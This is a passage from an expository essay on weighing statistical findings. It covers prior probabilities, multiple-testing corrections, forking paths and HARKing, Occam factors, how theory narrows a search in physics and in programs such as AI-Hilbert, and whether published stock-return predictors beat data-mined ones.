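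The number of candidates does not appear in the formula. If 1 per cent of candidates are real, the expected share of finds that are real is the same whether the analyst tests a hundred or a million. A wide search does harm because the extra candidates are usually less likely to be real. The shopkeeper can think of perhaps five things that plausibly affect her trade, so the other 195 candidates have to be things like copper prices and football attendances. If she already had good reason to suspect the river, testing copper prices as well would not make the river any less likely. The wide search counts against the river only if she had no particular reason to suspect it beforehand.

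### Ioannidis and medical research

The medical researcher John Ioannidis made this calculation famous. Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, uses R for the ratio of true to false hypotheses in a field and β for the chance of missing a true one. His formula for the share of findings that are true is

(1 − β)R / (R − βR + α)

It is equivalent to the formula above, but R is an odds rather than a share. Pauker (2005), in *The Clinical Interpretation of Research*, complained that Ioannidis had made the result harder to follow by plotting a probability against an odds.

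His example is a search through 100,000 gene variants for links to schizophrenia, where about ten variants have a real effect. With 60 per cent power and a 5 per cent threshold, a variant that just passes is 12 times as likely to be real as it was before the test, but the chance is still only 12 in 10,000. Geneticists now use much stricter thresholds for such searches.

The claim in Ioannidis's title does not follow from this arithmetic alone. Autzen applied the formula to Ioannidis's own priors without allowing for bias. A positive finding had a 94 per cent chance of being true in a large randomised trial with an even prior, and a 62 per cent chance in an exploratory study of disease risks with a prior of 1 in 11. Only massive searches gave mostly false findings. Ioannidis had put the chance for exploratory studies at about 20 per cent, because he assumed that biased analysis and reporting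 would add many more false findings.

In their response, Goodman and Greenland (2007) agreed that false claims are more common than many people suspect. But they thought the proof was partly circular, because the model weakens the evidence so much that no study can raise a low prior more than modestly. Ioannidis (2007) replied that his equations accept any threshold, and that even without bias, most findings outside large trials probably have less than an even chance of being true. That depends on how many hypotheses are true in the first place. *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* recounts that critics have called his assumptions about this pessimistic.

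### A higher hurdle for stock-market patterns

Finance researchers have spent decades looking for *factors*, which are features of companies or the economy that explain why some shares earn more than others. They usually judge a factor by its *t-statistic*, the estimated effect divided by its standard error. A t-statistic of 2 corresponds roughly to a 5 per cent significance threshold. Harvey, Liu and Zhu (2016), in *… and the Cross-Section of Expected Returns*, argued that after so much searching a new factor should need a t-statistic above 3, which corresponds to a threshold of about 0.3 per cent.

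Harvey, Liu and Zhu catalogued 316 factors proposed to explain stock returns and applied three standard corrections for multiple testing. The simplest, *Bonferroni*, keeps the chance of even one false find to at most 5 per cent by dividing the threshold by the number of tests. With 316 tests, a 5 per cent threshold becomes 0.016 per cent, and the required t-statistic rises to 3.78. Holm's method gives the same guarantee but is slightly less strict. The third method limits the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of finds that are false. In their example, ten hypothetical factors all pass when tested one at a time, but only three pass under Bonferroni, four under Holm and six under the third method.

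Harvey and colleagues also thought that a factor derived from economic theory should face a lower hurdle than one found by a purely empirical search, since a theory leaves less room to search. This is an example of a higher prior justifying a lower threshold, although they thought a t-statistic of 2 was too low in either case.

A high hurdle can reject many real effects if they are common. Chen (2018), in *Do t-Statistic Hurdles Need to be Raised?*, imagines 1,000 false factors and 1,000 true ones, of which 1,000 in all pass the usual hurdle. About 50 of the false factors pass by luck, so only 5 per cent of the finds are false, and a higher hurdle would mainly throw away real ones. His general rule is that, to keep false finds to 5 per cent, the hurdle needs to rise only if the share of tested factors that are false is larger than the share that pass.

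Chen's argument uses the results of a large search as evidence of how common real patterns are, which the Bonferroni correction ignores. If none of the analyst's 10,000 candidates were real, about 500 would pass by luck. In the original search 575 pass, so luck could account for up to 87 per cent of them. With the better candidates 2,000 pass, so luck could account for 25 per cent at most. The analyst can work this out without knowing in advance how many candidates are real.

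In finance, the share of false factors is hard to estimate because researchers rarely publish the factors that fail. Chen's estimates from published results ranged from 0 to 70 per cent, and the hurdle needed to keep false finds to 5 per cent ranged from 0 to 3. Published results were therefore not enough to determine whether the hurdle should go up or down.

Chen (2021), in *Most claimed statistical findings in cross-sectional return predictability are likely true*, notes that even in mechanical searches of company accounts, including one through 29,000 ratios, at least 20 per cent of candidates pass a significance test that 5 per cent would pass by luck. If researchers do no worse than a blind search, luck can explain at most a quarter of the factors they publish (5 ÷ 20), so at least 75 per cent are true. Harvey and colleagues had concluded that most claimed findings in financial economics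 are likely false.

Chen traces the conflict to the word "false". In his reading, Harvey and colleagues count a factor as false if it misses the higher hurdle, but a factor with a t-statistic of 2.5 may well be real. He calculates from their own estimates that as few as 9 per cent of the finds are false in the ordinary sense. This seems right, but a factor is "true" in Chen's sense if it was more than luck in the period studied. An investor also needs the factor to last, which Chen says he did not examine.

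Harvey and colleagues accept that their corrections can be too strict when the tests overlap. Their list includes four versions of one measure of share-price volatility, and four nearly identical tests are less likely to produce at least one false positive than four separate ones.

### Searches that leave no trace

To make these corrections, someone has to know how much searching took place. Harvey and colleagues estimated that their sample was missing 71 per cent of the factors researchers had tried.

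Suppose ten teams independently test the analyst's original 10,000 candidates, and the public hears only about the patterns that at least one team finds. Nearly all of the 100 real patterns will be announced, but so will about 40 per cent of the accidental ones, because each has ten chances to pass. The share of announced patterns that are real falls from 14 per cent to about 2.5 per cent. If the teams also reported their failures, the real patterns would be easy to pick out, because they would pass about eight tests in ten and the accidental ones would rarely pass more than one or two.

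Even one repeat greatly raises the share of patterns that are real. If the analyst keeps only the patterns that pass a second test on fresh data, she has 64 real patterns and about 25 false ones, so 72 per cent are real. Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007), in *Most Published Research Findings Are False*, recommend replication for this reason. They cite a survey of reported links between genes and common diseases. Of the 166 links that researchers had studied at least three times, six had been consistently replicated.

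#### Forking paths

A researcher with a single hypothesis can also search many patterns without noticing. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, imagine a psychologist who expects Democrats to do better at a mathematics problem about health care and Republicans at one about the military. She can explain an effect that appears only among men by saying that men are more ideological, or one that appears only among women by saying that women are more sensitive to context. She can also decide how to classify independents after seeing the data. She may run only one test, but she would have run a different one if the data had been different, so a chance pattern had many ways to count as support for her hypothesis.

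Gelman and Loken's real example is an experiment by the psychologist Daryl Bem, who reported in 2011 that students could sense the future position of erotic pictures on a screen, but not of other pictures. Bem told critics that earlier research had led him to predict the success with erotic pictures, and that he had made no prediction about the others. Gelman and Loken had no reason to doubt him, but pointed out that a result significantly worse than chance would also have fitted the theory, because arousal might interfere with precognition.

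Gelman and Loken argue that researchers can fairly be criticised for analyses they never ran, because a significance threshold refers to how often the whole procedure would give a false positive, and the procedure includes what the researchers would have done with other data. Researchers can avoid the problem by fixing the analysis in advance. The problem also matters much less when effects are large and measurements precise, as they were for Balmer.

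Ioannidis's model includes a term for this kind of bias. Suppose 10 per cent of the analyses that should have failed are reported as finds anyway. In the original search, the share of real finds drops from 14 per cent to 5 per cent. With the stricter test it drops from 83 per cent to 5 per cent, because the bias adds about 990 false finds to the 10 that arose by chance. With the better candidates it drops only from 80 per cent to 59 per cent. The two remedies are therefore interchangeable only if the search is honest, and a good prior protects better against hidden searching. The calculation somewhat understates the benefit of the stricter test, since in practice it should also be harder to manipulate an analysis into passing a stricter threshold.

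#### Hypotheses written after the results

A researcher can also choose the hypothesis after seeing the data and present it as a prediction. In *HARKing* (1998), the psychologist Norbert Kerr named this practice "hypothesizing after the results are known". *The Costs of HARKing* compares a researcher who does this to a Texan who shoots at a barn, paints targets around the holes and claims to be a good shot.

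The usual objection to choosing a hypothesis after seeing the data is that it hides the number of tests. Someone who tests 20 false hypotheses at the 5 per cent threshold has a 64 per cent chance of at least one pass, and can then report that one alone. Mohseni argues in *HARKing* that the reliability of a finding depends instead on the prior odds of the hypothesis, and that the practice does harm only if hypotheses chosen afterwards tend to have worse priors than those chosen beforehand. Suppose 10 per cent of planned hypotheses are true but only 2 per cent of late ones are. With the analyst's usual test, a planned hypothesis that passes has a 64 per cent chance of being true, and a late one has a 25 per cent chance. A reader who mistakes the late one for a planned one will be much too confident. If the data had instead led the researcher to a more plausible hypothesis than her original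 one, the late hypothesis would be more likely to be true.

Mohseni's argument works for hypotheses drawn from a list that existed before the data, but not for a hypothesis that the researcher has shaped to fit the data, because such a hypothesis could hardly have failed.

### What flexibility costs

Bayes' theorem can penalise a hypothesis that could have fitted almost anything. Say the shopkeeper is forecasting next week's takings to the nearest $100 and has two hypotheses. The vague one, that takings depend on the river somehow, gives each of 20 possible amounts a 5 per cent chance. The sharp one gives $2,100 and $2,200 a 45 per cent chance each and spreads the remaining 10 per cent evenly over the other 18 amounts.

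If she takes $2,200, the likelihood ratio is 0.45 ÷ 0.05, or 9 to 1 in favour of the sharp hypothesis. If she takes $1,500, it is 9 to 1 against. A successful prediction supports the sharp hypothesis because a failed one would have counted against it.

Afterwards, a supporter of the vague hypothesis can point to a version of it, "the river leads to takings of $2,200", that fits perfectly. But before the result, that version was only one of twenty. The physicist David MacKay called this fraction the *Occam factor*, after the principle that simpler explanations are preferable. MacKay (2003), in *Model Comparison and Occam's Razor*, gives the approximation

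evidence for a hypothesis ≈ fit of its best version × Occam factor

where "evidence" means the probability that the hypothesis gave to the data. For a hypothesis with one adjustable number, the Occam factor is roughly the range of values that still fit after the data arrive, divided by the range allowed beforehand. If the takings could have risen by anything from $0 to $500 per foot of water, and the records narrow this to a $50 range, the factor is 1/10.

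Each additional adjustable number introduces another factor to multiply by. If every coefficient narrows to a tenth of its range, the combined factor is 1/100 for the shopkeeper's two-coefficient straight line and 1/100,000 for her five-coefficient curve, so the curve has to fit a thousand times better to be as well supported as the line.

MacKay's example is the sequence −1, 3, 7, 11. The rule "add 4" fits it, and so does the rule that each number x is followed by −x³/11 + 9x²/11 + 23/11. He supposes the first kind of rule needs two whole numbers, a start and a step, each between −50 and 50, so the chance of getting the right pair is about 1 in 10,000. The second kind needs a start and three fractions, each with thousands of possible values, and its chance of producing the sequence is about 2.5 in a trillion. Even if the two kinds of rule were equally plausible to begin with, the data favour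 "add 4" by about forty million to one.

The exact figure depends on the ranges MacKay chose. Doubling the range allowed for a parameter halves its Occam factor, although the best fit stays the same. MacKay accepts this because, he argues, nobody can make an inference without assumptions. Since the factor depends on the range, the penalty is for how much a hypothesis allows, and a model with many parameters may receive only a small penalty if each can vary only slightly.

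The Occam factor does not penalise hypotheses tailored to the data. MacKay's *Bayesian Interpolation* discusses the "Sure Thing", the hypothesis that the data would be exactly what they turned out to be. It has no adjustable parameters and fits perfectly, so its evidence is higher than that of any sensible rival. It loses only because there was an equally good Sure Thing for every other possible data set, and the prior probability must be divided among them all. The Texan's painted targets fail for the same reason.

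### Where priors come from

A prior can sometimes be based on a record of similar cases. If six of 166 gene links held up, the next reported link from that literature probably deserves a low prior. But the prior can depend heavily on which cases count as similar. Autzen gives the example of an HIV test that misses 3 per cent of infections and wrongly flags 10 per cent of uninfected people. A gay man in London tests positive. If his doctor uses the infection rate among all British men, 2.3 per thousand, the chance that he has HIV is 2 per cent. With the rate among gay and bisexual men in London, 135 per thousand, it is 60 per cent. Autzen criticises Bird's use of a single low prior for all medical hypotheses on the same grounds.

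General knowledge of a subject can also give a rough prior. Ioannidis did not know which gene variants affect schizophrenia, but he used what was known about its heritability to guess that about ten in 100,000 did. Earlier studies of the same question can inform the prior too. By 1971 five trials with about 300 patients had given good evidence that antibiotics prevent infections after colon surgery, so researchers who tested them again later in the decade should have started with a high prior.

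A mechanism is a third source of prior probabilities, so the shopkeeper could start from even odds if she knew about the boats. A better-tested mechanism should raise the prior more. Bird argues that hypotheses derived from physics deserve higher priors than those derived from biology because physical theories have stronger experimental support.

Many scientists distrust the use of prior probabilities. Wren (2005), in *Truth, Probability, and Frameworks*, objected that Ioannidis was begging the question, since nobody can know these probabilities in advance. A more serious worry is that a researcher who is prejudiced against a result can give it a low prior and keep their existing view.

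However, anyone who leaves out the prior still assumes one implicitly. Believing every pattern that passes the analyst's original test means acting as if the prior were at least 1 in 17, because below that a pattern that passes is more likely false than true. If the prior is stated, critics can dispute it and try other values. Suppose a sceptic gives a pattern a 1 per cent chance of being real and an enthusiast gives it 20 per cent. After the pattern passes once, their estimates are 14 and 80 per cent. After a second pass, on independent data, they are 72 and 98 per cent, and after a third both are above 97 per cent, though someone who started at exactly zero would still be at zero.

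The shopkeeper can also score her priors against new data. If she writes down a 20 per cent chance for each of fifty patterns, about ten should hold up. If only one does, her priors were far too high. If the patterns she disliked hold up more often than she predicted, that is a sign of prejudice. Scoring takes many patterns and a long wait, so it works better for an analyst who tests hundreds of candidates a year than for a shopkeeper with one river.

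## How a candidate mechanism narrows the search

The shopkeeper has two hundred weekly series and no idea why any of them should be related to her takings. Once a lock-keeper tells her about the gravel bar and the boats, she can rule out most of the series before she sees another week of takings.

### What the boats rule out

Suppose she had considered any rule linking her takings to one of the 200 series. The series might lead or lag the takings by one to four weeks, or move in step with them, which makes nine possible timings. It might push takings up or down. The relation might be a straight line, a sudden step, a hump or a curve that levels off. That gives 200 × 9 × 2 × 4 = 14,400 candidate rules.

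| Restriction | Reason | Rules left |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 14,400 |
| Variable | Only river height, mooring fees, fuel prices and boat-hire bookings could change how many boats reach her | 288 |
| Time order | Crews buy provisions when they moor, so only same-week rules survive | 32 |
| Sign | High water and bookings bring boats; high fees and fuel prices keep them away | 16 |
| Shape | There are only so many boats on the river, so the effect must level off | 4 |

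The last row is a conservation argument. The supply of boats is limited, so takings can't rise with the river forever, even if a straight line fits the records so far.

If exactly one of the 14,400 rules is real and she has no reason to favour any of them, each has a 1 in 14,400 chance. If she gives the boat story an even chance, each of the four surviving rules has about a 1 in 8 chance. So a mechanism she only half believes can raise a pattern's prior probability about 1,800-fold.

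Physicists can also use units, because both sides of a formula must have the same ones. Say someone wants a formula for the time p that two bodies take to orbit each other, and suspects that it depends on the distance d between them, their total mass m and the gravitational constant G. They try

p = k × dᵃ × mᵇ × Gᶜ

where k is a pure number and each exponent is a multiple of one half between −3 and 3. With 13 values for each exponent, there are 2,197 combinations. If they know that wider orbits take longer and that a stronger pull shortens them, a must be positive and b and c negative, which leaves 216. Units leave one. G has units of distance³ ÷ (mass × time²), so only c = −1/2 gives a time. Cancelling the leftover distance and mass then requires a = 3/2 and b = −1/2:

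p = k√(d³/(Gm))

Units don't determine the value of k. They also don't determine whether the total mass is the right quantity, because the ratio of the two masses has no units, and multiplying the formula by any function of that ratio would leave its units unchanged. The calculation also depended on knowing that gravity was involved, since no combination of distance and mass alone has the units of time.

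If the boats explain the pattern, other things besides winter and a new marina should stop it. If the council dredges the gravel bar, every boat will get through at any water level, and the river level will stop affecting takings even though the boats still come. If the water rises so high that boats can't fit under the bridge, takings should fall. Neither has happened yet, so searching her records could not have revealed either exception.

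### Koopmans and Vining on business cycles

Economists argued over the value of such restrictions in the 1940s. Arthur Burns and Wesley Mitchell, of the National Bureau of Economic Research, had collected hundreds of economic series and dated the peaks and troughs of business cycles. They divided each cycle into nine stages and averaged how each series behaved from stage to stage, without committing to a theory of what causes the cycles. In 1947 Tjalling Koopmans reviewed their book under the title *Measurement Without Theory*. He compared their work to Kepler's, which described the planets' orbits without explaining them, and urged economists to look for explanations, as Newton had.

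Koopmans argued that economists already use some theory when they choose which series to collect, so they should state it. He also argued that nobody can judge how reliable a measured pattern is without a probability model of how the data arose. His best argument, about policy, was that a pattern in the averages is the joint result of what households, firms, banks and the government do. Suppose investment has always turned down some months before employment. If the government starts subsidising investment in slumps, some of the behaviour behind that pattern will change and some won't. Only someone who has separated the two can work out whether employment will still follow investment.

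In a 1949 reply to Koopmans, Rutledge Vining defended the Bureau's approach. He said that the statistical methods Koopmans recommended were for estimating and testing existing hypotheses, and that nobody had a theory of how to look for new ones efficiently. Koopmans wanted to build on a theory of how individual households and firms make choices, but nobody had shown that it could account for business cycles. If economists used only that theory to decide which facts to collect, they might never collect the ones that would correct it. Vining also thought that an economy might have regularities that nobody could deduce from the behaviour of individuals.

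Koopmans's argument about policy is hard to fault, but it is an argument for having a correct theory, and Vining was right that economists did not yet have a well-tested one. Newton could also test his theory of gravity against Kepler's laws, which Kepler had found without it.

### Programs that search with a theory

Kepler's third law, which relates the size of an orbit to the time it takes, has since become a standard test for programs that look for formulas. Most of these programs use *symbolic regression*, which builds formulas from a list of operations, such as addition and square roots, and keeps those that fit the data best. This can take a lot of data. One well-known program, AI Feynman, recovered all 100 formulas in a physics benchmark from 100,000 noiseless observations of each. With ten slightly noisy observations of each, it recovered 40 of the 81 formulas tested (Cory-Wright,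 Cornelio and colleagues, *Evolving Scientific Discovery by Unifying Data and Background Knowledge with AI Hilbert*, 2023). *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) notes that only a few of the formulas that fit a small or noisy dataset agree with established theory.

AI-Descartes, which appeared in a journal in 2023, was an early attempt to use that theory. Cornelio, Dash and colleagues (2021), in *AI Descartes*, combined symbolic regression with a theorem prover, a program that checks whether a statement follows from given axioms. For Kepler's law, the axioms were:

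- The bodies balance about their common centre: m₁d₁ = m₂d₂, where d₁ and d₂ are their distances from it and d = d₁ + d₂.
- Gravity pulls them together with force Gm₁m₂/d².
- Keeping the second body on its circle takes a force m₂d₂ω², where ω is its angular speed.
- These two forces are equal.
- The period is p = 2π/ω.

The first axiom gives d₂ = m₁d/(m₁ + m₂). Setting the forces equal gives ω² = Gm₁/(d²d₂), which becomes G(m₁ + m₂)/d³ after substituting for d₂. Therefore

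p = 2π√(d³/(G(m₁ + m₂)))

This supplies what units could not: k is 2π, and the masses simply add.

The prover tries to derive each candidate formula from the axioms. If it fails, the system measures how far the candidate's predictions are from those the axioms imply, first at the data points and then across the whole range of the data. Finally, it extends the range of one variable at a time by a factor of ten. If the error grows, the candidate has the wrong dependence on that variable.

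For pairs of stars, the symbolic regression produced three leading candidates. The best fit was a sprawling formula that was never wrong by more than 0.15 per cent on the data. The worst of the three was wrong by up to 0.53 per cent:

p = √(d³/(0.9967m₁ + m₂))

In the units used, this formula is Kepler's law with 0.9967 in place of 1. It was the only one of the three that depended correctly on both masses and on distance, so the check against theory selected the formula that a search by fit alone would have ranked last. The prover could not strictly derive it, because 0.9967 is not 1, and none of the other Kepler candidates was exactly derivable either.

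For the planets of the Solar System, the best candidate was p = √(0.1319d³), which leaves out mass. It was accurate to 0.6 per cent because all the planets orbit the same Sun and their own masses are tiny compared with the Sun's. More measurements of the same planets would never have revealed that the star's mass matters. The axioms show that the formula will fail around a heavier star, and by how much. A candidate for planets around several stars was within 17 per cent at every data point, but at some combinations of mass and distance between those points its error was more than 550 times the correct value.

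Cornelio and colleagues also tried the system on methane sticking to the surface of mica. The amount of gas on the surface should be zero at zero pressure, rise with pressure and then level off as the fixed number of places for molecules fills up. One candidate formula was off by at most 5 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for the formula that follows from the theory. But the better-fitting formula gives a negative amount of gas at very low pressure.

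AI-Descartes finds formulas first and checks them afterwards, so it fails if the search never produces the right one. AI-Hilbert, which Cory-Wright and colleagues published in a journal in 2024, uses the theory during the search. It minimises a weighted sum of the formula's error on the data and its distance from anything the axioms imply. In a toy problem where the answer was x = y, it needed one data point when it had both the axioms and a preference for simple formulas, two with the axioms alone, and four without them. The researchers compare an axiom to infinitely many observations that all count against formulas outside a certain family but don't help identify the right formula inside it.

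Axioms can be wrong or missing. AI-Hilbert can limit how many axioms it uses and drop those that lead to a poor fit. With real measurements, it recovered Kepler's law even after Cory-Wright and colleagues had added an incorrect formula to the axioms. A later system, AI-Noether, looks for missing axioms. *Bridging the Gap Between Scientific Laws Derived by AI Systems and Canonical Knowledge* (2025) describes a test in which AI-Noether identified the missing law of gravitational force from Kepler's law and an incomplete set of axioms.

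### Predicting orbits without the force law

These programs started with a theory. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues asked whether a neural network could arrive at one just by learning to predict. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on ten million simulated solar systems. Given a planet's past positions, it predicted the next one almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999 on systems it had not seen.

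Vafa and colleagues then trained the network further on a small number of examples of the gravitational force on each planet. If it had been using something like Newton's law to predict positions, a few examples should have been enough for it to predict the forces well, but its predictions were poor. They used symbolic regression to find the law those predictions followed, and got a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

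Two replies appeared in February 2026. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues argued that the extra training had destroyed what it was meant to measure. Every star in the extra training data had the same mass, and the network lost information about speed and distance as it adapted to that narrow set. The researchers repeated the experiment without changing the network, and fitted one linear formula to its internal activity. The forces this formula gave had a correlation of 0.91 with the true ones, compared with 0.05 after the extra training.

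This is good evidence that the network contained approximate information about force, though the average error was about 25 per cent. Vafa and colleagues had anticipated this kind of test and objected that it can show that a quantity is recoverable from a network without showing that the network uses it. The two groups were measuring different things. People value Newton's law largely because they can apply it to new problems, and the original result still stands on whether the network can do that. A similar difficulty arises with video. *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (2026) reports that models trained only to predict pixels reproduce physical laws "to varying degrees", and warns that a wrong video does not necessarily mean that the model lacks the law.

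Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blamed the network's design. They changed how it represented positions, added noise during training, and varied how many past positions it could use. With 100 positions, its internal activity encoded the shape of the orbit's ellipse almost exactly and the force only roughly. With two positions, it encoded the force almost exactly. Under Newton's laws, two successive positions are enough to determine the next if the time step is short, so this restriction left few ways to predict the next position without computing the force.

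The network that fitted ellipses predicted better because a curve through many points is less sensitive to noise than a force calculated from two. Liu and colleagues speculate that the force-based network would do better in situations unlike its training data. They also describe the restriction to recent positions as a minimal assumption, and it is mild, but they already knew Newton's laws when they chose it.

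Sometimes no amount of predicting an object's motion can reveal the law behind it. Yuan and Liu (2026), in *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?*, compare gravity, which weakens with the square of the distance, with a spring-like force that grows in proportion to distance. If the two are equally strong at a distance of 1, an object circling at that distance moves identically under both, and a perfect recording of any length can't separate them. If the object is instead released from rest at a distance of 2, its initial acceleration is 1/4 under gravity and 2 under the spring. Someone with both candidate mechanisms in mind can work out that this experiment would distinguish them.

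### Loose stories and wrong ones

A mechanism helps only if it excludes some of the possible rules. If the shopkeeper supposed only that the river affects people's moods, takings could rise or fall, in any week and along any curve, and she would still have all 72 rules for the river. The philosopher Daniel Steel has remarked that people can easily imagine a mechanism linking almost any two social variables. Even a real, well-studied mechanism may not determine whether an effect is positive or negative. *Assessing the role of evidence of mechanisms in causal extrapolation* (Pérez-González and Iranzo, 2021) gives the example of isoprenaline, a drug that acts on both the heart and the blood vessels and can either raise or lower blood pressure.

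A precise mechanism that is wrong does more damage. If rain was driving walkers into the shop, the shopkeeper has crossed out the real rule, and no amount of data on the four remaining rules will lead her to it. Astronomers made this kind of mistake for about two thousand years by building planetary orbits only out of circles. Kepler gave up circular orbits when his best attempt missed the observed position of Mars by 8 arcminutes, about a quarter of the full Moon's width.

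The mistake is still easy to make because the constraint usually holds for some systems. *LaWM* (2026) points out that most neural networks with built-in physics assume that energy is conserved, whereas objects in real videos lose energy to friction or gain it from a push. Its system estimates those forces separately for each clip. An easy precaution for the shopkeeper is to keep running the wide search in the background, with a strict threshold, and to take notice if something she crossed out keeps predicting better than the boats do.

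### Carrying a mechanism to a new place

A mechanism correctly identified in one place may not operate in another. Suppose a trial in one region finds that small loans make households better off because the households spend the money on durable goods. *What's (Successful) Extrapolation?* (Khosrowi, 2021) uses an example like this to set out what a forecaster must assume to expect the same result in a second region. Households there must also spend the loans on durable goods and benefit from them as much, and no other effect of the loans can cancel the benefit. If older people invest more of what they borrow, the forecaster also needs to know the borrowers' ages.

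Checking all this could take a study of the second region nearly as thorough as the original trial, and a forecaster who had such a study would hardly need the trial. To know that a result carries over, one may already need the knowledge it was supposed to provide, a problem Steel called the *extrapolator's circle*. The problem is worse for more ambitious forecasts. Predicting the size of the loans' effect in the second region takes much more information than concluding that they will have some effect, because it requires numerical details that, as Khosrowi notes, background theory rarely supplies.

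Steel's solution was to compare the two populations only at the stages of the mechanism where they are likely to differ. If any earlier difference would show up at a late stage, comparing that stage may be enough. For example, toxicologists can compare how rats and people metabolise aflatoxin, a poison produced by mould, without feeding it to people to see whether they get cancer.

Pérez-González and Iranzo doubt that this often justifies extrapolation. The shortcut fails if some causal route bypasses the late stage, and researchers rarely know enough to rule that out. An unknown mechanism may also mask the one they have traced. For example, exercise makes soldiers on fixed rations lose weight, but people who choose their own meals may respond by eating more.

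They think mechanisms are much more reliable for warning against an extrapolation than for supporting one. To show that two populations are alike, you have to check every stage at which they might differ, but a single relevant difference is enough to block the inference. An unknown mechanism would undo the warning only if it cancelled that difference exactly. One of their examples is a nutrition programme in Bangladesh that advised mothers on feeding their children, as an apparently successful programme in southern India had done. In many Bangladeshi households, the men bought the food and the mother-in-law decided how to share it out, so advising the mothers achieved little.

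The asymmetry seems real, but it arises partly because the warning is a weak claim. Pérez-González and Iranzo say only that a relevant difference makes the extrapolation unjustified, and accept that the effect may still occur in the new population. Whether a difference is relevant also depends on the question. If borrowers in the second region are a little older, a forecast of how much the loans will help could be wrong, but the age difference is a poor reason to doubt that the loans will help at all.

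## Does theory improve prediction? Evidence from finance and genetics

Hearing about the gravel bar raised the prior of a few rules about 1,800-fold, but only because the shopkeeper gave the boat story an even chance of being true. How far to trust a plausible explanation is partly an empirical question. We could test it by comparing many patterns that experts had explained with many that nobody had, to see which kind predicted new data better. Researchers have done nearly this with share prices, and geneticists have made two related comparisons, with opposite results.

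### Mining company accounts

Finance journals have published more than 200 *predictors*, the usual name for stock-market factors that are features of individual companies. *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?* (Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann, 2022) compared these with the results of a purely empirical search.

They started with 242 items, nearly all from company accounts, such as inventories, long-term debt and rental expense. A computer divided each item by each of 65 items that are usually positive. It also divided the yearly change in each item by an earlier value of another. After removing duplicates, they had 29,315 ratios, and nobody checked whether any made economic sense.

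Each ratio defines a trading strategy. Every June, an investor buys the tenth of companies with the highest ratio and bets against the tenth with the lowest, or does the reverse if that has paid better in the past. The strategy's return is the difference between the two groups' returns.

For each published predictor, Chen and colleagues tested every ratio's strategy over the years that the original paper had studied, weighting large and small companies as the paper had. They kept the ratios whose strategies had a t-statistic above 2, about 6,000 each time, and used the average return of those strategies as the benchmark.

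To make the strategies comparable, the researchers rescaled each one to earn 100 basis points (1 per cent) a month in the original years, so the later figure is also the percentage of the return that survived. For example, a strategy that earned 50 basis points and then 30 is rescaled to 100 and then 60. After the original samples ended, the published predictors earned 53 basis points a month and the mined ones 51.

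The mined ratios might have had an unfair advantage if their past results were stronger. So Chen and colleagues repeated the comparison using only ratios with a t-statistic within 10 per cent of the published predictor's and an average return within 30 per cent. They also tried leaving out ratios whose returns had a correlation above 0.10 with the published predictor's, in case the search had rediscovered it. Neither change made much difference to the results.

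Even the most famous predictors did not consistently beat their benchmarks. *Book-to-market*, which favours companies whose shares are cheap relative to the value in their accounts, earned 61 basis points a month after its original sample, without rescaling, while similar mined ratios earned 65. *Momentum*, which favours shares that have recently risen, earned 72 basis points, compared with 52 for its benchmark.

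The computer search also found many of the patterns that economists later published. Chen and colleagues ran it on data from 1963 to 1980 and looked at the 20 accounting items that gave the strongest results. All 20 belonged to themes now familiar from the journals. For example, companies that expand their assets quickly tend to have poor returns afterwards, which leading papers reported only in the 2000s. On average, the 20 patterns did not weaken between 1981 and 2004, but they became much weaker after that.

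But the search relied on theory more than it appears to. Chen and colleagues also tried Campbell Harvey's idea of grouping companies by the first, second or third letter of their ticker symbols, the abbreviations that exchanges use for shares. This gave 3,160 strategies, about a ninth as many as the accounts gave. Those with t-statistics above 2 earned roughly nothing afterwards.

Anyone who searches for predictors in company accounts rather than ticker symbols is already relying on a little theory. A share is a claim on a company's profits, so the accounts should contain some information about its value, and there is no reason why its ticker should. The main result therefore compares detailed theories with this very general one. The published predictors perform much better than those found by searching ticker symbols.

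### Risk, mistakes or no explanation

Chen and colleagues read the original papers and sorted 173 predictors by the explanation each paper gave:

| Explanation | Predictors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | 34 | Companies that own a lot of property suffer more in bad times |
| Mispricing | 105 | Investors react too slowly when a company buys back its own shares |
| Agnostic | 34 | Small companies earn higher returns, for unclear reasons |

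If risk explains a pattern in returns, the pattern should persist after it is published. Investors who demand a higher return for holding shares that do badly in a recession should still demand it after reading about the pattern in a journal. A pattern that comes from investors' mistakes should shrink as they learn.

In an earlier version of the paper, the risk-based predictors lost about 66 per cent of their return after the original sample periods ended, compared with 43 per cent for the others. The gap of 23 percentage points had a standard error of about 15, so it could easily be due to chance. But the fall within the risk-based group was much too large to be due to chance, which is evidence against the claim that risk-based patterns last.

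Mathematical rigour did not help either. Only 24 of the 173 predictors came with a mathematical model, and only six of those models had parameters chosen to match important features of real data. Those six predictors did worst on average, though six is too few to conclude much. One was the property predictor in the table, for which Selale Tuzel built a detailed model of an economy with many different firms and matched it to American data. After her sample ended in 2005, the predictor earned 8 basis points a month until 2023.

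In their June 2024 abstract, Chen and colleagues reported that predictors with risk explanations or economic models underperformed. The abstract of their December 2025 revision makes a weaker claim, that about half the return survives for many kinds of research, including these, and that only agnostic research shows signs of doing better. In *The Emperor Has No Alpha*, the trader Samir Varma reports that agnostic predictors in this revision kept between 9 and 31 percentage points more of their return, depending on the measure. He reports that published predictors as a whole kept 56 per cent of their return, against 50 or 51 per cent for the mined ones, or 60 against 52 per cent after adjusting for market movements.

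Varma goes too far in concluding that the less theory a predictor has, the better it does. Many of the agnostic predictors use past share prices, which were not among the 242 items, so the benchmark contained nothing like them. These predictors may have done better simply because past prices are a good source of predictors. Another possible explanation is that journals demanded stronger statistical results from papers without a theory, but the agnostic predictors still did better when Chen and colleagues matched them to ratios with similar t-statistics.

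### What a theory would have to do

Chen and colleagues use a simple model to work out when theory should help. They split a pattern's return in the original sample, r, into two parts:

r = μ + ε

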